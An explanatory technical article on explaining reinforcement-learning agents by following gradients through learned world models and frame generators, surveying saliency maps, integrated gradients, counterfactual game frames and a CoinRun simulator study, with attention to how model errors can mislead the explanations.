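# Explaining agent behavior by differentiating through learned world models, and when the model misleads

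## Following gradients from an action back through a model of the world

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a game player, a household robot, or the planning software of a self-driving car. Explaining one of its actions means finding what caused it. Researchers who study neural networks often look for causes with gradients, which measure how much a network's output would change if part of its input changed slightly. But some of what led to an agent's action may have happened outside the network, in the world, and a gradient computed inside the network stops at the network's input. One remedy is to train a second neural network to imitate the world, then compute gradients through the two networks joined together. An analyst can then trace a decision to things that happened many steps earlier. However, every such explanation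 depends on the second network, so it may describe that network better than it describes the agent.

Differentiating through a learned world model is an old technique for training agents. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) trace it to Werbos in 1974 and Schmidhuber in 1990 in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* Using it to explain an existing agent is newer.

### The agent, its world and the copy

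The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into an action. The real environment is wherever the agent's actions take effect, which may be a street, a kitchen, a video game or a simulator that programmers wrote by hand. At each moment the environment is in some state, such as a ball's position and speed. The agent receives an observation, often only a partial view of the state, such as one camera image. It then acts, and the environment moves to its next state.

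A world model, or learned simulator, is a neural network trained to imitate the real environment. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) define it as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and action. They note that many authors now use the term far more loosely. The narrow definition is enough for following gradients.

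Images contain many thousands of numbers, so world models commonly compress them. The model encodes a state, or a whole sequence of states, as a fairly short vector of numbers called the latent. A rollout is the sequence of states and actions produced when the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, the policy picks an action for that state, and so on. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence from the real environment. A rollout and a trajectory that start from the same state will diverge once the model makes an error.

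### What a single-frame saliency map leaves out

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature contributed to an output, and a saliency map shows these scores over an image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made such maps by blurring a small patch of the current game frame, measuring how much the policy's scores for its possible actions changed, and repeating this across the frame. One of their agents beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time. While it lined up its winning shot, the map showed the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that worked because the opponent was predictable.

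This procedure changes only the current frame and holds earlier frames fixed, so the map covers only what the agent took from this frame for this action. Most explanations of individual decisions are limited in the same way. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) counted 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences. More recently, *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) also holds the planner's stored state fixed when computing maps for a planner that works from images, and rightly calls the result a local sensitivity.

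If an agent presses a light switch and then reacts to the light, a saliency map of the later frame will correctly highlight the lit part of the room, but it will not show that the room is bright because the agent pressed the switch. Giving the policy memory does not solve this. One can follow gradients back through the memory to earlier frames, but the press affected the later observation through the wiring of the house, and no connection inside the network corresponds to that wiring. *Saliency as causality*, a draft article on an agent that plays the video game CoinRun, gives this example and uses the term "external memory" for causes that travel through the environment.

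Agents do rely on this sort of memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes policies that have no memory of their own but act as if they did, because they alter what they will perceive later. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, measured how much this kind of memory reduces the capacity an agent needs. They trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid, with or without the shortest path visible on the ground. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. Someone who looked for route information only in the smaller network would miss what the visible path provides.

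The delay between cause and effect can also be long. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, ran a Pong agent in a version of the game whose screen sometimes went black, and its score fell from 21 to 15. Only two of the fifteen blackout steps were responsible for the drop. One of them, at step 536, made the agent lose a point at step 600, so a saliency map of frame 600 would miss the cause.

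### The closed-loop gradient

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, works backward from an output and multiplies derivatives layer by layer. It needs a derivative for every operation along the way. A video game's program usually doesn't provide these derivatives, and neither does a physical environment such as a room with a light switch, but a world model does because it is a neural network.

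Write *s*ₜ for the state at step *t* and *a*ₜ for the action. The policy π and the world model *f* together produce a rollout:

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ),  *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) sets up its rollouts in this form. If the model is stochastic, fixing the random draws in advance makes the rollout a deterministic function that one can differentiate.

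A function with several inputs and outputs has many derivatives, and the table of all of them is its Jacobian. The rollout needs three such tables at each step. Let *A*ₜ say how the next state depends on the present state when the action is held fixed, *B*ₜ how the next state depends on the action, and *K*ₜ how the action depends on the state. A small change in the present state then reaches the next state by two routes. It carries over directly, through the world's own dynamics, and it also changes what the agent does, which changes the next state in turn:

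∂*s*ₜ₊₁/∂*s*ₜ = *A*ₜ + *B*ₜ*K*ₜ

*Learn for Variation* (2026), a paper on planning flight paths for autonomous aircraft, draws the same contrast. An open-loop sensitivity takes the actions as given; the closed-loop version adds the policy's reaction to the state. Chaining the steps together gives the closed-loop gradient of the action at step *T* with respect to the first state:

∂*a*ₜ/∂*s*₀ = *K*ₜ (*A*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ₋₁*K*ₜ₋₁) ⋯ (*A*₀ + *B*₀*K*₀), evaluated at *t* = *T*

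Over *T* steps, multiplying out the brackets turns this product into a sum of 2 to the power *T* terms. Each term takes either *A* or *BK* from every bracket and represents one path from the first state to the final action. *A* stays in the world, while *BK* passes through one of the agent's actions. A boulder that has been rolling toward the agent since the beginning can affect the agent's final jump along the path that uses only *A*. The light switch affects the final reaction through a path that includes an action, because the agent saw the switch and pressed it, which led to the light it then reacted to.

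When a policy has memory, gradients can also follow paths inside its network. Li, Huang and Duan (2026), in *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?*, separate the paths that end inside the network that writes the memory from those that leave it through a stored observation and continue back through the physics to earlier actions. They isolate a path with a stop-gradient, which leaves a value unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. This removes one class of path from the gradient without changing the rollout.

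Anyone reusing code from agent training should check where it contains stop-gradients. Ma and colleagues report that current practice places one at the policy's input, which deletes every *BK* term, and that this didn't reduce performance. Li, Huang and Duan made the equivalent cut for a simulated quadrotor, and its tracking error rose by 51% to 107% on average, depending on how well the policy could observe the quadrotor's velocity. So whether the cut harms training probably depends on the task. The cut is a mistake in an explanation either way, because the deleted terms are the agent's own reactions.

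The states along the trajectory can come from the real world instead of the world model. *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models* (2023) runs the policy in the real world, records the trajectory, and takes only the derivatives from a model. An analyst could do the same, and the explanation would then describe real events, though its derivatives could still be wrong.

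### A worked example

Let state and action each be a single number, with

next state = 1.2 × state + 0.5 × action,  action = −state

Without the agent, any disturbance in this world grows by a fifth at every step. The agent's actions counteract this growth. In the notation above, *A* = 1.2, *B* = 0.5 and *K* = −1, so each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and two steps multiply it by 0.49. The action is −1 times the current state, so the derivative of the action two steps later with respect to the first state is −0.49.

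The factor 0.49 is the sum of four paths, two of which pass through the agent once:

| Path from the first state to the state two steps later | Effect on that state | Effect on the action taken there |
|---|---|---|
| World only | 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 | −1.44 |
| One pass through the agent | 2 × 1.2 × (−0.5) = −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Two passes through the agent | (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Total | 0.49 | −0.49 |

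The total is modest because large terms of opposite sign mostly cancel. Without the agent's intermediate corrections, a disturbance would grow to 1.44 times its size, but the corrections remove most of it. A stop-gradient at the policy's input would leave only the 1.44, and the analyst would believe that the first state's influence grows over time when it actually shrinks.

A closed-loop gradient always describes an agent in a particular world. In this calculation, only the −1 comes from the agent. The 1.2 and the 0.5 come from the world, or from whatever the world model has learned in its place. If the same agent were in a world with 0.9 instead of 1.2, the derivative would be −0.16, although nothing about the agent would have changed.

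The split into paths is also harder to get right than the total. Suppose the world model is trained only on data from this agent. The action is always minus the state, and each recorded state is 0.7 times the one before. A model that learned "next state = 0.7 × state", with no dependence on the action, would fit these data perfectly and give the correct total of −0.49. But its split would attribute the whole effect to the world and none to the agent's corrections. Separating the two requires data in which the action varies independently of the state.

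### Sensitivities and causes

A plain gradient attribution is the derivative of the output with respect to an input feature, evaluated at the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example of how this can mislead. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, yet *x* clearly mattered, because the output would have been 0 instead of 1 if *x* had been 0.

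Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input *x* with a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of the feature, such as a black image. One moves in a straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

attribution of feature *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the one-variable case, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. In general, the attributions of all features add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

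The two methods give different results in the worked example if the agent cannot push harder than 1 in either direction. If the first state is 3, the agent pushes at full strength at every step, so a slightly different start would not change its actions and the plain gradient is zero. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0 where the agent would not push at all, attribute the entire action of −1 to the first state. Along the line from 0 to 3, the gradient is first −0.49, then −0.84, then −1.44 and finally 0, because the corrections reach their limit one after another and drop out of the product.

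Integrated gradients are not always better than the plain gradient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete methods of this family can do no better than random guessing at how a model behaves near a given input, because their scores also depend on what the model does near a distant baseline. For example, the first state of the agent with limited strength has an attribution of −1, but a small change to that state has no effect. The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and looking at the output.

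To say that a switch caused an agent's reaction is ordinarily to make a claim about what the agent would have done if the switch had been left alone. An analyst can test that claim by changing the switch, holding everything else fixed, and observing what the agent does. A gradient is weaker evidence. A switch is either on or off, and the derivative at "on" may not predict what happens at "off". Greydanus and colleagues add that following a gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so the change it describes may be one that could never occur. The analyst is also differentiating the policy joined to the world model, so the actual environment affects the result only as far as the model has captured it.

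A gradient is still evidence of how changing an input would affect the output. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compares gradient attributions in a prediction network with the effect of shifting each input by one standard deviation, and finds the two highly correlated, most closely on linear data. Gradients also require less computation than interventions. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Matryoshka attribution* that a single backward pass scores every variable at once, whereas interventions require one run of the network for each variable, though gradients can be an unreliable approximation to those interventions. A sensible use of the closed-loop gradient is therefore to pick out the few earlier events where an intervention is worth the extra computation.

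### Whose model of the world?

An external world model is one that the analyst built and the agent never used. The copy of CoinRun is external because its makers kept the agent's weights fixed and trained only the simulated game around it. An internal world model is one that the agent trained in or plans with. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a "dream", a rollout of its own learned model, and then transferred the policy back to the actual game. The later Dreamer agents also learn from imagined rollouts.

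The effect of an error in a world model depends on whether the analyst or the agent uses the model. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a door will open. If only the analyst uses the model, an attribution to the door describes a situation the agent never faced. If the agent planned with it, the error is part of why the agent acted as it did, and a good explanation should include it. Explaining what actually happened in the room, such as why a light came on, still requires an accurate model of the room, whatever the agent expected.

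The policy and the world model are not always separate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes systems in which one generative network learns future observations and actions jointly. Such a network has no separate policy and world-model Jacobians to multiply, so which factors belong to the world and which to the agent becomes a matter of interpretation.

### Three sources of error

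Infidelity is any difference between the world model and the real environment, either in the values the model predicts or in their derivatives. If the model in the worked example had learned 1.3 instead of 1.2, the derivative of the later action would have been −0.64.

An off-distribution latent is unlike the latents the world model was trained on. The model still predicts a next state from it, but the prediction is unreliable.

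A smoothing artifact is an attribution that exists only because the world model replaced a sudden change in the real environment with a gradual one. For example, a real light switch does nothing until a finger presses it, but a model that has smoothed this threshold predicts that the room brightens slightly as the finger approaches. The gradient then attributes some of the light to the finger's approach.

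## Generated game frames that reveal an agent's weaknesses

The simplest version of the method leaves out the dynamics. It uses a generator, a neural network that turns a latent into a picture. A generator trained on game frames models what the world can look like at one moment, but not how one moment leads to the next. An analyst can still connect it to a policy and follow gradients through both to find what the agent would have to see to act in a certain way, or to rate its prospects as very good or very bad. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this approach to look for flaws in agents for 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. Unlike a saliency map, which can only explain an existing frame, their method generates the frames.

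### Why optimizing the pixels directly fails

Without using a generator, activation maximization can show what an image classifier responds to. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one of the network's outputs, such as its score for "dog". With some smoothing, the noise starts to look like a dog. Rupprecht and colleagues tried this on a game agent, adding blurring, jitter, rotation and other standard remedies, but got only "fooling examples", images that produce a very high output but look nothing like the game.

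*Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a CoinRun agent, reports the same failure. The method gave only "featureless clouds of color", even after the researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated characters and objects. They suspect that CoinRun requires little visual ability, because an agent can play it well by picking out a few small arrangements of pixels. These shortcuts work on the narrow range of images that the game produces but respond unpredictably to other images, which make up most of what a search over all possible pixels encounters. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) similarly reports that the edge detectors in the first layer of Atari agents are never as crisp as those of vision models, perhaps because the games are visually so simple.

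A generator restricts the search to pictures that resemble the game, but every result then depends on the generator as well as on the agent.

### Training the generator and searching its latents

Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play, with one action in ten chosen at random, and collected 10,000 frames. On these they trained a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a frame into a latent of 100 numbers (strictly, a mean and a spread for each number), and its decoder *g* rebuilds the frame. For a frame *s* and its reconstruction *ŝ*, training minimizes

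*L*(*s*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*ŝ*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)² + η‖*q*(*ŝ*) − *q*(*s*)‖² + λ KL

The first term is the per-pixel reconstruction error. The weight *w*ᵢ is pixel *i*'s share of the total in a gradient-based saliency map of the agent. A plain autoencoder weights all pixels equally, so its error barely increases if it leaves out the ball in Pong, which covers only a few pixels.

The second term compares the agent's outputs *q* on the two frames. For most of the Atari agents, *q* contains one number per action, the agent's estimate of the future reward if it takes that action now. The third term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output is from a standard Gaussian distribution. When it is small, a random draw from the Gaussian usually decodes to a reasonable frame, so the search can start from a random draw.

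After training, the agent and the generator stay fixed and only the latent *z* changes. The search uses gradient descent to minimize an energy:

*E*(*z*) = *T*(*q*(*g*(*z*))) + α*R*(*z*)

Here *T* is a target that the analyst chooses, and *R* is again the divergence from the Gaussian, which discourages off-distribution latents. (The danger from such latents is greater when an optimizer searches over whole plans.) The gradient of the target is a product of three factors:

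∂*T*/∂*z* = ∂*T*/∂*q* · ∂*q*/∂*s* · ∂*s*/∂*z*

The middle factor comes from the agent and the last from the generator. The tables *A* and *B* of the closed-loop gradient do not appear here because the generator does not predict a next state.

The targets use a soft maximum, which is an average of the action values that gives exponentially more weight to the higher ones:

*M*(*q*) = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ exp(β*q*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β*q*ₖ)

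For large β this is close to the highest value. The corresponding soft minimum is *m*(*q*) = −*M*(−*q*).

| Target | Quantity to minimize | Frames it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| One action, such as "left" | −*q* for "left" | The agent assigns a high value to going left |
| *T*⁻ (low value) | *M*(*q*) | Even the best action has a low value |
| *T*⁺ (high value) | −*m*(*q*) | Even the worst action has a high value |
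| *T*± (critical) | *m*(*q*) − *M*(*q*) | One action is very good and another very bad |

Rupprecht and colleagues print the last two targets with the opposite sign. Minimizing the energy with those signs would not produce the frames they describe, but their results do fit the descriptions. In Name This Game, a diving game, the critical frames show the diver near the pipe that refills the air supply. In Kung Fu Master, they show enemies approaching from both sides while the fighter's health is low.

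### Letting the agent play on reconstructed frames

A generator that leaves out something the agent relies on will produce misleading frames. To test for this, Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play the actual game but replaced every frame it received with the generator's reconstruction. If nothing important is missing, the score should stay the same. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

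| Game | Plain autoencoder | Saliency-weighted error only | Full loss | Original frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Q*bert | 26 | 28 | 31 | 64 |
| Atlantis | 95 | 98 | 109 | 108 |

In Pong, an agent that normally wins lost when it played from the plain autoencoder's reconstructions, and training with the full loss restored its entire score. In Q*bert, the agent kept less than half of its score even with the full loss. The generator's images of Q*bert therefore lack something the agent uses, so frames optimized with that generator are much less trustworthy than those for Pong.

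This is a good test because the agent loses an actual point if it misjudges the ball in a reconstructed frame. But the test only covers latents encoded from actual frames, and the search moves on to latents that no frame produced. A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that a person sees in the reconstruction what the agent responds to. The second term of the loss rewards any picture that gets the right outputs from the agent, and a faint pattern of pixels might do that as well as a visible ball.

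The saliency weights raise a more serious problem, because the agent's responses determine which details the generator keeps. If the agent doesn't respond to an object, the first term gives the object's pixels little weight, and the second term doesn't penalize removing the object because the agent's outputs stay the same. The generator may then draw the object badly or leave it out, even when the agent should respond to it and its failure to do so is the kind of weakness an analyst is looking for.

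### Low oxygen and missing pedestrians

In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which a given action had a high value, many showed an almost empty oxygen meter. This happened for every action, although going up is the only sensible one when oxygen is that low. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, ran it in the actual game several times, and found that it died mainly of suffocation rather than collisions with enemies.

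The frames alone supported a weaker conclusion. A high value for "left" does not mean that the agent would go left, because the value of "up" could be higher. The saliency maps also put most of their weight on the submarine and nearby enemies, so training did little to make the generator draw the meter accurately. If the agent really was insensitive to the meter, the search would not have favored one oxygen level over another, and the levels in the generated frames may have been close to arbitrary. That would fit the diagnosis, but the runs in the actual game are needed to establish it. Rupprecht and colleagues concede that someone could have found the flaw by going through the 10,000 training frames, though looking at a handful of generated ones is much faster.

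The driving experiments used an agent rewarded for speed and for avoiding pedestrians. In one experiment, searching for frames that made the agent brake produced mostly cars and people, but also an empty road, which showed that it sometimes braked unnecessarily. In another, the agent trained in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully, at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The researchers then generated 16 frames with the low-value target. These contained red lights and other cars, but none showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers concluded that the agent had probably not learned that hitting pedestrians is bad. To check, they moved it to a version of the simulator in which people crossed while looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

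The conclusion was right, but the 16 frames were poor evidence for it. The generator learns from frames of the agent's own driving, presumably in the environment with careful pedestrians, where near-collisions rarely occur. The energy also penalizes latents far from those that the training frames produced. So the same generator would probably have shown no collisions even for an agent that assigned them a very low value. To test whether the agent or the generator explains the missing collisions, one could train the generator on frames that include near-collisions, or give the agent one such frame and check the value it assigns. Rupprecht and colleagues settled the question with a more direct test, in which they changed the environment.

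*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) introduced a collection of more than 200 modified Atari tasks, with changes such as different colors or simpler dynamics. These changes rarely trouble people but often make agents fail. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) generates whole environments to suit a given policy's weaknesses, which are measured as failure rates rather than inferred from pictures. The success rate of one agent that searches simulated houses for objects depended most on how visible its target was, with a gap of 28.5 percentage points. Training the agent further on environments built around its weaknesses raised its success rate from 82.1% to 85.6%, whereas random or merely difficult environments helped very little.

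Generated frames can show situations nobody recorded. Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated frame with the most similar training frame, counting a pixel as different if its color had changed by at least 25%. They found that 73% of the generated frames differed in more than a fifth of their pixels. This rules out simple copying, but it doesn't show that the new situations could occur, since a smeared or impossible frame would also count as new.

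### Changing a frame until the agent acts differently

A generator can also start from an actual frame and look for the smallest change that would make the agent choose another action. The changed frame is called a counterfactual state. Saulières found only five methods that produce counterfactual states for game-playing and similar agents. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the earliest of these that works on images.

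Their main technical concern was "holes" in latent space, which are pockets of off-distribution latents between the latents of training frames. A gradient search can easily end up in one, and the decoded image may then look nothing like the game.

Olson and colleagues therefore search in a space with fewer holes. They take the activity of the agent's last hidden layer, which is 256 numbers, and compress it to 128 with a Wasserstein autoencoder, a type whose training makes the latents fill a chosen distribution and keeps similar inputs close together. If *z*₀ is the code for the original frame and *a*′ the desired action, the search minimizes

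‖*z* − *z*₀‖² + log(1 − *p*(*a*′ | *z*))

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the agent becomes more likely to choose *a*′. A separate generator then draws the new frame from the new action probabilities and an encoding of the original frame, which is trained to exclude information about the agent's choice. The generator therefore has to use the probabilities to draw anything related to that choice. Some holes remained, and one generated Seaquest frame contains two submarines, which never occurs in the training data.

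Olson and colleagues then tested the frames on people who were not machine-learning experts. In the first study, 30 participants rated frames of the game Space Invaders from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Actual frames scored 4.97 on average, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The difference between actual and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but with a gap of almost one point, this doesn't prove that people can't tell them apart.

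The second study tested whether the frames help people find a defect. The researchers trained two Space Invaders agents to about the same score and hid the player's ship from one of them. Participants watched a video of each agent and guessed which was defective, then studied 20 explanations and guessed again. One group of 30 saw counterfactual frames, and another 30 saw the nearest actual frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had chosen a different action.

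| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | Named the specific defect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest actual frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The generated frames were less realistic than the actual frames but showed fewer changes from the original. The actual frames often differed from it in many irrelevant ways, such as extra aliens or a restarted game. The first group's improvement was large, while the second group's decline was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

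In *GANterfactual-RL*, which Olson co-wrote, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested whether such generated frames correctly showed what would change each agent's action by giving the frames back to the agents. Only 18% of the frames produced the intended action in the normal Space Invaders agent, 17% in the defective one, and between 20% and 28% in three Pacman agents. Most of the frames were therefore not counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues point out that nothing in the original training forces the finished frame to produce the intended action.

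The participants did so well because the ship never moved in the frames generated for the defective agent, while other objects often changed. They could identify the defect from this pattern, whether or not any single frame would have changed the agent's action. The study shows that people can discover which object an agent doesn't see, but it is much weaker evidence that they can learn how an object would have to change for the agent to act differently.

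*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) later found much higher success rates. It applied Olson's method to other agents in three Atari games and a highway simulator, and the method produced the intended action in 71% to 100% of cases. But in some games the frames repeatedly showed the same scene, and in Pong the method drew two paddles, faded the ball and altered the score. Huber and colleagues may have found lower rates partly because of how they fed the frames back to the agents. Atari agents receive the last four frames at once so that they can detect motion, but Huber and colleagues copied one generated frame four times, so nothing moved. Generating a sequence of frames would avoid this problem. The missing motion can't fully explain the lower rates, though, because they copied frames from their own method the same way, and those still succeeded in 46% to 70% of cases.

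Samadi and colleagues do generate all four frames, and they penalize any change outside the regions that a saliency map of the agent highlights. The penalty makes the changes smaller and the frames more believable. It also brings back the problem with Rupprecht's weights, because the generator is penalized for changing any object that the saliency map misses.

Huber and colleagues also gave participants a harder task than spotting a defect. Three Pacman agents had different reward functions, and participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent's strategy. On average, they got 0.8 of the three agents right without explanations, 1.18 with Olson's frames and 1.65 with the new ones. Neither kind of frame helped them predict which agent would survive longer or score more points.

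### Keeping the search among likely scenes

In *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents from a Jointly Trained Generative Latent Space*, Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) tried to keep the search realistic by correcting it as it goes. Their autoencoder learns to reconstruct the agent's observations and to predict measures of the agent's behavior from the same latent. One measure is riskiness, the gap between the values of the best and worst actions. To find a riskier version of a scene, the search moves the latent a small step along the gradient of predicted riskiness, then takes a second step toward more likely scenes.

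The likelihood of a scene is hard to compute, so Yeh and colleagues use a substitute. An autoencoder tends to replace unfamiliar elements with familiar ones, which means that an unlikely scene changes a lot when one encodes and decodes it again. With encoder *f* and decoder *g*, the corrective step reduces this change:

*z* ← *z* − λ₂ ∇‖*g*(*z*) − *g*(*f*(*g*(*z*)))‖

They tested the method on a pole-balancing task, a grid game and a custom scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, with 600 queries in each. They also tried interpolation, which moves in a straight line from the original latent toward the latent of the nearest recorded scene with the desired outcome. It stops as soon as the predicted outcome has changed enough. The table counts anomalous StarCraft scenes, such as ones with half-drawn units or two copies of a unique building.

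| Training of the latent | Likelihood step | Interpolation | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations and behavior together | Yes | 4 | 46 |
| Observations and behavior together | No | 20 | 48 |
| Observations only | Yes | 69 | 107 |
| Observations only | No | 150 | 107 |

The likelihood step greatly improved interpolation but barely helped gradient search. This may be partly because Yeh and colleagues chose the step size that gave the lowest anomaly score for each interpolated scene, but used one fixed size for gradient search. Joint training helped gradient search more, cutting the anomalies from 107 to 46. Gradient search also produced scenes far closer to the original, with an average difference score of 83, compared with 1,746 for the nearest recorded scenes.

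Gradient search reached the desired outcome in 97% of the StarCraft queries, but success was measured by the autoencoder's own prediction of the agent's behavior. Yeh and colleagues designed the method for cases where an analyst has only recordings of an agent, and they did not test whether the generated scenes changed the agent's actual behavior. Given what Huber and colleagues found when they ran that check on Olson's frames, the 97% is best read as a measure of the autoencoder's predictions. Yeh and colleagues also did not test whether the scenes help people understand an agent.

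## A CoinRun agent inside a neural copy of its game

In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the video game CoinRun, placed an already trained agent inside the imitation, and followed gradients from the agent's actions back through both networks. They used this to generate whole sequences of frames. A single frame can show an agent next to a hazard, but a sequence can also show how the agent got there and what it does next.

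In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a randomly generated level to reach a coin at the far end. Boxes are safe to land on, while buzzsaws, moving enemies and the lava at the bottom of chasms are deadly. The team's agent was a recurrent network, which keeps its memory in a vector of numbers called the hidden state and updates it at every step.

Lee Sharkey presented the work for a team that also included Max Chiswick, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco. Two undated documents describe it, the slides of the talk and the draft article *Saliency as causality*. The slides cite papers from 2021, so the talk took place that year or later. The project probably started after March 2021, since the CV that Sharkey (2021) prepared that month doesn't mention it and describes research on a different agent.

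The team apparently never finished the article. Braun later listed it as still in progress. Sharkey later co-founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, and a subsequent profile, MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, names other papers but not this one. The draft has only the note "TODO: Statistics" where it should report how often the agent died with and without the team's modifications. The draft is best read as a description of a method, with some observations the team made by eye.

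### How the copy works

The copy is a variational autoencoder, like the frame generator that Rupprecht and colleagues used, but each latent stands for a sequence instead of a frame. Its decoder contains two networks. One is the agent, whose weights stay fixed. The other is the simulator, an LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) with 1,024 units, followed by a few layers that turn its memory into a picture. In outline, the decoder repeats three operations:

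*o*ₜ = *D*(*h*ₜ),  (*a*ₜ, *m*ₜ) = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ₋₁),  *h*ₜ₊₁ = LSTM(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *h* is the simulator's memory, which serves as the world state, *D* draws the frame *o*, and *m* is the agent's memory. The latent determines how the sequence starts. Training changes only the simulator, which has to learn the game but not the agent's behavior, since the agent supplies that.

A world model trained on one agent's play can learn to ignore the actions. To check for this, the team replaced the trained agent in the decoder with an untrained one, and then with a program that always jumps to the right. If the simulator had ignored actions, the character would have kept playing like the trained agent. According to the draft, the dynamics stayed "roughly realistic" in all three cases. This is decent evidence that actions matter in the copy, but not that they have the right effects. A stricter test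 would feed the same sequence of actions to the game and the copy from the same starting frame and measure how fast the two diverge.

The team also made the game easier to simulate by turning off its background images, so their copy, with its black backgrounds, can't show mistakes that those images would cause. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues studied another CoinRun agent with backgrounds on and found two such mistakes. At one moment, the agent mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, which raised its estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. At another, it mistook its own gray-blue character, crouching in front of a mottled background, for a buzzsaw, which lowered the estimate from 94% to 85%.

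The copy also makes the agent always take its most likely action, whereas a CoinRun agent normally draws its action at random from the probabilities it computes. If the most likely action has a probability of 90% at each step, only about 12% of actual 20-step runs will consist entirely of such actions. The copy therefore leaves out most of the agent's runs, including some of its failures. Hilton and colleagues examined failed levels one by one and found that an unlucky draw often contributed to the failure.

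The team suspected that a simulator of this size could not learn CaveFlyer, a related game with richer dynamics, although they didn't finish the training. They also considered their architecture primitive and expected newer ones to do much better.

### Searching for sequences

With the simulator trained, the search works as it does for single frames, except that the gradient now runs through a whole simulated sequence. Chiswick and colleagues show results for several targets. Some use the agent's value output, its estimate of the reward still to come. Because CoinRun rewards only reaching the coin, this is roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level. They searched for sequences with a high or low value throughout, and for sequences in which it rises or falls, using the target

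(average value in the second half) − (average value in the first half)

A value can only fall across several frames, so this target is new compared with Rupprecht's work on single frames. It is also the most useful target for finding weaknesses, since a sudden drop means the agent ran into something it hadn't expected.

However, a surprising drop in value may come from an error in the simulator. In the real game, a level ends when the agent reaches the coin, but the simulator sometimes failed to learn this and play resumed. The agent's value should be very high just before it touches the coin and lower when it then finds itself in the middle of another level, so a search for falling values could easily settle on this error. The resulting sequence would correctly show how the agent responds to those frames, but the agent would never receive them in the real game. To rule this out, an analyst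 would have to rebuild the scene in CoinRun and see whether the value still drops.

The same applies to searches for chosen actions, such as moving backward for the entire sequence. The slides show the percentage of actions that match the target as the search proceeds. If the search succeeds, some series of frames leads the agent to move backward. This is true of the real agent because the copy contains its actual policy, but a CoinRun level may not be able to produce those frames.

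The search also cannot reliably find scenes that were missing from the simulator's training levels. Koch, Langosco, Sharkey and colleagues studied agents that had learned a simple movement rule instead of the intended goal. Their CoinRun agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run right" led to the same behavior. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. A simulator trained on the original levels would be unlikely to generate a coin halfway through.

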